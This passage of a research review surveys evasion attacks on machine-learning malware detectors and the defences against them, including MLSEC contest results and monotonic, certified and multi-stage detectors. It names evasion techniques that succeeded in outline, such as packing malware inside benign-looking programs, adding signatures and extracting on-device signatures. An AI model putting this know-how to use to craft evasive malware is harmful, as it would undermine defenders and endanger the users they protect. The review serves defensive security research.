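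They ran each original and each modified program three times and compared the function calls, the processes started, and the sandbox's list of recognised actions. A modified program passed if at least two of the three records matched those from a run of the original by 95% or more. The table shows, for some of the changes, how many of the 100 programs passed. A dash means the tool did not offer the change.

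| Change | gym-malware | Pesidious | MAB-Malware | AMG (the team's own tool) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Append bytes at the end | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Rename a section | 89 | 89 | 99 | 100 |
| Remove the certificate | 22 | – | 90 | 91 |
| Add a section | 4 | 85 | 75 | 98 |
| Add an imported function | 20 | 42 | – | 66 |

Appending bytes was almost always safe. Adding a section, which should be harmless in theory, broke 96 programs with one tool and two with another. Whether a change preserves behaviour depends heavily on the software that makes it. Kozák and colleagues partly blame a programming library that makes unnecessary changes when it rewrites a file, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because Pesidious uses the same library and kept 85 programs working.

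Gym-malware, which Hyrum Anderson and colleagues built before he co-founded MLSEC, had the worst results. The GAMMA paper listed gym-malware's changes as functionality-preserving, but two years later Demetrio and colleagues wrote that the attack could break programs and needed a sandbox, a judgement the counts support.

Testing each change once, before any attack begins, is a compromise between design and test. It avoids running every version of every file, but it can miss failures that appear only when an attack combines several changes. The test programs came from a fresh installation of Windows 10, and malware is probably less well-formed. Kozák and colleagues did not test GAMMA's software either, although they note that its creators had not checked by experiment that it preserves a program's functionality.

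### Programs that depend on their own file

Even a correctly added section can break a program, because the PE format's rules govern how Windows loads the program but not what the program then does with its own file. In *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection*, Ling, Wu and colleagues (2021) separate three requirements: the file must keep a valid format, still run, and still do its malicious work.

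Some malware stores data after its last section and finds it by counting from the start of the file. If an attacker inserts a section, that data moves, and the program reads the wrong bytes. The attack in *PhantomCall* (2026) adds a section of dummy functions and reroutes some of the program's calls through it. Of 1,706 modified files that evaded one of three detectors, 147 (8.6%) failed to preserve the original behaviour in a sandbox test. For two of the three detectors, moved data was the main cause of failure.

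*A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2024), which introduced a related attack, found that over 91% of its modified files kept their behaviour, compared with less than half for an older attack. It links some failures to the same kind of appended data, even though the modified files followed the format's specifications. These attacks also rewrite code, so their failure rates do not apply directly to GAMMA. But GAMMA can insert sections too, and two of RAMEN's new changes move later content further into the file, so both should cause the same problem in malware that reads data from fixed positions in its own file.

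Preserving behaviour by design can still be useful when around one in ten files fails, because an attacker with many files does not need all of them to work and could exclude those with appended data beforehand. A researcher, however, cannot count every evasive file as a success without running it.

### What a sandbox test can miss

A sandbox provides evidence only if the malware behaves there as it would on a victim's computer. *A Measurement Study of AI-Environment Realism Gaps in Malware-Analysis Sandboxes* (2026) calls the assumption that it does fragile and notes that malware authors have attacked it for more than a decade. Malware increasingly checks which software a computer runs, as well as looking for signs of a virtual machine.

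A broken file can pass a test that compares sandbox recordings. If the original malware recognises the sandbox and does nothing, a modified version that has lost its malicious function may also do nothing, and the two recordings match. The *PhantomCall* test guarded against this by including only malware that made at least 20 calls to Windows functions in each of two runs, so its success rate applies to malware that is active in a sandbox. Scano and colleagues ran their Android tests on a real phone, partly because much modern malware detects emulators.

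Random behaviour can cause the opposite error and make a working file fail the test. *Tarallo* (2025), which attacks detectors that monitor running programs, executed each original and modified file five times and still could not rule out that some differences were due to chance. *PhantomCall* measured how much two runs of the same original differed and set the limit so that 99.5% of the originals fell below it. This allows for chance, but it applies one limit to a whole group of files, so if a few of them vary a lot between runs, a normally stable program can change noticeably and still pass.

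The testing system can also fail, as it did in MLSEC 2020. Fabrício Ceschin and Marcus Botacin of SECRET reached the maximum score on 6 September. In the last hours of the contest Ryan Reeves overtook them with fewer queries, and the organisers declared him the winner. CUJO AI did not notice until it examined his solution that the platform had accepted every file for the final five days, including those that crashed. The organiser had introduced the error while fixing a smaller one. After the correction, first place went to SECRET.

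### How failed programs change an attack's success rate

Scano and colleagues reviewed ten earlier Android attacks and found that none had used a test that could reliably show that the modified apps kept their behaviour. Most researchers had checked only that the apps could be rebuilt, installed or started.

They then tested apps published by the creators of one such attack, ADE. All 100 passed the installation check. Of 50 that the team ran, 20 avoided the errors it looked for in the system logs, and only 8 still made the same function calls as the originals. The installation check alone would have made ADE appear to preserve every app.

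Another attack, AdvDroidZero, evaded DREBIN with 84% of the malicious apps in one dataset, but only 28 of 50 modified apps passed the behaviour test. The team multiplied the evasion rate by the share of apps that still worked, which gave an estimated success rate of 48%. This assumes that apps evading DREBIN are as likely to work as those evading the other detectors in the study. The same calculation lowered the success rate of the team's own attack from 96% to 88% on a newer set of apps.

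## Defences against realistic attacks

A detector is robust against realistic attacks if it still flags every working file that an attacker could make from a malicious program. In the notation of Pierazzi and colleagues, h(φ(T(z))) must stay positive for every sequence of changes T that satisfies the constraints. Many robustness studies instead use a standard from work on images, which requires the score h(x + δ) to stay positive for every perturbation δ below a certain size.

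A detector can withstand small perturbations to feature vectors but fail against realistic changes to files, or the reverse. Some small perturbations produce vectors that no program can have, so misclassifying them does the defender no harm. A single change to a file, such as adding a megabyte of harmless content, can move its vector much further than the limit on perturbation size allows. Under either standard, a claim of robustness means little without the false alarm rate.

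### What got past the detectors in the competition

Five contestants got a working file past a model in 2020, and the most successful of them mostly applied one generic change to every file instead of searching for the best change for each. Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues (2020) describe how they won in *No Need to Teach New Tricks to Old Malware*. They first added harmless text and random bytes, as they had in 2019, which earned 44 of 150 points and got no file past the strongest detector. They then encoded each malicious program and hid it inside another program that resembled ordinary software. This got all fifty files past all three detectors, at an average of about five queries per point. The runner-up, who added digital signatures to the files, scored 47.

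The winners needed so few queries partly because they had built one of the three detectors. Still, Quiring and colleagues, who had built another, concluded that most contestants had relied on expert knowledge of Windows programs rather than methods designed to mislead a learned model.

CUJO AI checked ten files on VirusTotal and found that the winning files also evaded some commercial products that nobody had targeted, though some engines flagged a modified file after missing the original. Ceschin and colleagues looked at five products advertised as using machine learning. For the file whose modification affected these products most, all five detected the original but only one detected the modified version.

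Attackers outside the contest may work similarly. Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues, including Hyrum Anderson and Fabio Pierazzi, titled a position paper "Real attackers don't compute gradients". *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese's group could not identify anyone who had used gradients in a real attack. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) adds that academics with no malicious intent carried out some of the reported "real-world" attacks.

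The lack of known cases is weak evidence, because a successful evasion may go unnoticed. Attackers also don't need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best, whom a defence that only hides its gradients would not stop. For tests against malware from real attackers, Joyce and colleagues offer the files in EMBER2024 that initially went undetected, although some may have escaped detection only because they were new.

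### Layered defences in 2020 and 2021

PEberus, a detector built by Quiring and colleagues, won the defender track in 2020. It runs several checks on each file and flags the file if any of them detects malware, so an attacker has to get the same file past all of them.

The first checks are simple rules that target the semantic gap between what Windows processes and what the features reflect. They flag a file if the padding between sections contains anything but zeros, if the overlay is unusually large for the file's size, or if two sections are identical.

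PEberus then applies six classifiers. Four are tree models that use different subsets of the EMBER features. All four omit header features such as the timestamp, which an attacker can easily rewrite, and two also omit the counts of byte values. The fifth counts short byte patterns and is designed so that added content can never lower its score. The sixth looks for signatures, which are byte patterns from known malware. PEberus also keeps a record of the files it has flagged and rejects new ones that closely resemble them, which hinders an attacker who improves a file step by step. Its creators chose not to record harmless files as well, because that might have pushed false alarms above the contest's 1% limit.

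The organisers compared the detectors on the working files that had evaded at least one of them. PEberus missed 23% of these files, the Paraná team's detector 58% and the EMBER model 94%. Most of the files PEberus missed came from the Paraná team, whose fifty encoded files all got through. Digital signatures worked on 18% of the files. A genetic algorithm that added harmless content, the method GAMMA uses, got no files past PEberus.

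This comparison somewhat favours PEberus, because the Paraná team could attack its own detector with full knowledge of how it worked. The rules still worked against added content, the kind of change much of the research had studied. They did not help against hidden content, and Quiring and colleagues recommend running programs as well as reading them.

In *amsqr at MLSEC-2021*, Mosquera assumed that attackers would eventually get past any detector and tried to slow them down. Contestants had to wait an hour between sandbox submissions, so every failed file delayed them. Mosquera's first layer compared a fingerprint of a file's first section with those of malware it had already flagged, because changes to that section are more likely to break a program. Further layers applied anomaly rules, including those from PEberus, and several models trained on two public datasets. The last layer was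 a randomised set of neural networks, which made the detector's behaviour harder to predict.

The winning detector, again from the Paraná team, was evaded 162 times, and Mosquera's came second with 193 evasions. CUJO AI reported that the best detectors missed less than 0.2% of almost 90,000 submissions. That figure depends heavily on how many failed attempts the contestants made, and one contestant used 55,701 queries. A more informative result is that the leading attackers got between 25 and 32 of the fifty files past all six detectors.

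For the first time, nobody achieved a perfect score. This does not prove that the detectors had improved, because the organisers had banned the method that won in 2020, which was to pack the unmodified malware inside a program that unpacks and starts it.

### Scores that added content cannot lower

The fifth classifier in PEberus is monotonic, which means its score can only rise or stay the same when a feature increases. A linear detector is monotonic if none of its weights is negative. The invented detector in the account of side effects is not monotonic, because an attacker could add a feature with a weight of −4. The choice of features also matters, because adding content to a file reduces each existing byte pattern's share of it. PEberus therefore counts how often each pattern occurs and ignores its share.

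This protection can make a detector less accurate, since signs that a program is harmless can no longer count in its favour. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) proves that accuracy need not fall in principle, because any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotonic one with the right processing of its features. But the proof does not provide the processed features, and in a trivial case the only one could be the verdict of an existing robust detector.

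In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) reduced the drawback for Android apps with a detector called MalSets. It converts each feature of an app, such as a permission or a web address, into 200 numbers. For each position, it keeps only the largest value among the app's features, then adds these values using non-negative weights.

Suppose there are only two positions, with weights 2 and 1, and a malicious app's largest values are 0.9 and 0.4. Its score is 2.2. The attacker adds a harmless feature with values 0.3 and 0.6. The first maximum stays at 0.9 and the second rises to 0.6, so the score increases to 2.4. Adding features cannot lower the score because it cannot reduce either maximum.

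The team used 224,965 apps from Google Play, trained each detector on those from 2021, and updated it every month with 400 newly labelled apps. The attackers could add at most 100 pieces of harmless code to each malicious app. The table gives each detector's F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, out of 100) without any attack. It also shows how much of the malware that the ordinary versions detected without an attack got past them in the white-box attack of Pierazzi and colleagues.

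| Detector | F1, ordinary version | Malware that evaded it | F1, monotonic version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN (linear) | 30.5 | 100% | 23.6 |
| Boosted decision trees | 38.1 | 100% | 23.9 |
| DeepDrebin (neural network) | 37.5 | 100% | 13.1 |
| MalSets design | 48.1 | 96.5% | 38.4 |

No malware evaded the monotonic versions. This result is mathematically guaranteed, so the experiment really measured the loss of accuracy. Whether that loss is worthwhile depends on how much malware attackers modify. Without attacks, the ordinary version of the MalSets design scored almost ten points higher than the monotonic version. When attackers modified all the malware and the detectors kept learning from the modified apps, the ordinary version scored 36.7, just below the monotonic version's 38.4. The ordinary version's score fell to 30.3 when attackers changed the apps further so that analysts would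 be less likely to select them for labelling.

The guarantee covers only additions, so it does not apply to Scano and colleagues' attack, which can also hide existing features, or to the encoded programs that won MLSEC in 2020. Herzog and colleagues note that Windows detectors also use header values and byte statistics, which do not behave like a list of features that can only grow.

### Training on evasive examples

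In adversarial training, the defender makes evasive versions of known malware, labels them as malicious and trains the detector on them. Versions that still work take a long time to make. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) measured 45.3 seconds per example for AIMED, an attack that modifies Windows files and tests them in a sandbox, and 0.002 seconds for a standard attack on feature vectors. They tested whether the feature-vector examples could replace the realistic ones.

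Before any such training, their detector caught 76.25% of AIMED's files. Training on low-compute examples made from 1,500 malicious files raised this to only 76.83%. Examples that satisfied known relations between the features did no better, at 75.75%, and using 6,000 low-compute examples made no difference. Training on AIMED's own files raised detection to 95.24% without making the detector less accurate on ordinary files.

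The unrealistic examples failed because they were unlike the realistic ones. On average, AIMED moved a file's vector 42 times the distance to the nearest harmless file, while the unrealistic attack moved it only 0.02 times that distance and in a rather different direction. In a parallel test on botnet traffic, the unrealistic and realistic examples pointed in nearly the same direction, and the unrealistic ones gave complete protection. Unrealistic examples can therefore work, but defenders have to check whether they resemble real attacks in their domain.

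Dyrmishi and colleagues tested their best detector against the same attack they had used to train it. *REPLICANT* provides a harder test by including an attack that was not used in training. Its own attack learns by trial and error which pieces of harmless code to add to an Android app. After seven detectors had trained against it, this attack succeeded 9.9% of the time, while the unseen attack, from Pierazzi and colleagues, succeeded 16.3% of the time. The detectors' average F1 in the first month of use fell from 80.4 to 74.8.

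The researchers then repeated the training with only half of the available pieces of code. Attacks succeeded 8.7% of the time when the attacker was limited to the same half, but 91.3% of the time when the attacker could use every piece. The detectors had learned to resist only the particular additions used in training, so a defender would have to repeat the training whenever attackers found new code to add.

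Results on Windows are also discouraging. Ceschin and colleagues retrained their MLSEC detector with 594 evasive files from the 2019 contest. The retrained detector caught all of the team's evasive files from 2020, but its false alarm rate on standard Windows programs rose from 0.1% to 78.54%. According to the team, this happened because its evasive files had the same features as harmless software.

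*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) reports that adversarial training only marginally improved a detector's resistance to an attack that modifies Windows files, and severely reduced its ordinary detection performance. The detector already resisted the attack fairly well without the training, which left less room for improvement.

### Guarantees from random deletion

Some defences give a mathematical guarantee that no change up to a certain size will alter the classifier's verdict. *RS-Del* (2023) does this for changes to a file's bytes. It makes many copies of a file, deletes bytes from each at random, classifies the shortened copies and takes the majority verdict. Its guarantee covers inserted, deleted and replaced bytes, whereas an earlier method covered only replaced ones.

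Insertions are the easiest case to follow. Suppose each byte has a 99% chance of deletion, and the classifier flags every shortened copy of some malicious file. If an attacker inserts r bytes, the chance that all of them are deleted from a given copy is 0.99^r, which leaves a copy that the classifier already flags. The classifier therefore still flags at least that share of the copies, which is a majority for up to 68 inserted bytes. Raising the chance of deletion to 99.9% extends the guarantee to 692 bytes, but the classifier must then judge each file from about one byte in a thousand.

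GAMMA, by comparison, typically added hundreds of kilobytes to a file. The guarantee in this example would not cover a change that large, although such a detector might still catch it.

*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) randomly changes groups of features instead of deleting bytes, and uses statistics to estimate how reliable the majority verdict is. The method made both a tree model and MalConv more robust, including against realistic rewritten programs, without reducing baseline accuracy. However, the guarantee covers only bounded changes, and AIMED's results show how far a real modification can move a file's features.

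### Detectors in several stages

Commercial products usually combine several kinds of detection, but their makers keep the details secret, so researchers have built imitations that they can examine openly. *SLIFER* (2024) checks signatures first, then applies a static model, and finally runs the more difficult files in an emulator, which imitates a Windows computer. In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (2026), Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues tested 37 versions of a similar system against GAMMA and against attacks that add bytes to the end of files. They used 700 malicious files and counted an attack as successful if any modified version of a file got through.

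In the most robust version of the system, signatures stopped about 75% of the attacks when the attacker did not know them, partly because material copied from harmless programs sometimes matched a signature. They stopped only about 25% when the attacker knew and avoided them. This is a serious weakness because products often store their signatures on the customer's computer, where an attacker can extract them.

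The last stage involves a trade-off between speed and robustness. The most robust version emulates every file that the first two stages classify as harmless, and takes at least four seconds per file on average. Faster versions emulate a file only if its score from the static model is between a limit δ and 1 − δ. They accept files with lower scores as harmless and flag files with higher scores. With δ at about 0.037, a malicious file that scores 0.03 is accepted without being emulated, so an attacker can evade the whole system by getting a low enough score from the static model.

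One fast version also trained its last stage only on the uncertain files, which left 3,373 examples. It still caught about 96% of ordinary malware with a false alarm rate of about 1%, so a test on unmodified malware would not have revealed that its last stage stopped almost none of the attacks that reached it.

Ponte and colleagues expect their results to overstate robustness. They prepared the attacks against the early stages only, because waiting for the emulator after every change would have taken too long. None of the attacks tried to disguise a program's behaviour, although *Tarallo* evaded two behaviour-based detectors with success rates of up to 99%. The team also did not test packing separately, so it is unclear whether the emulator would have caught the encoded files that won MLSEC in 2020.
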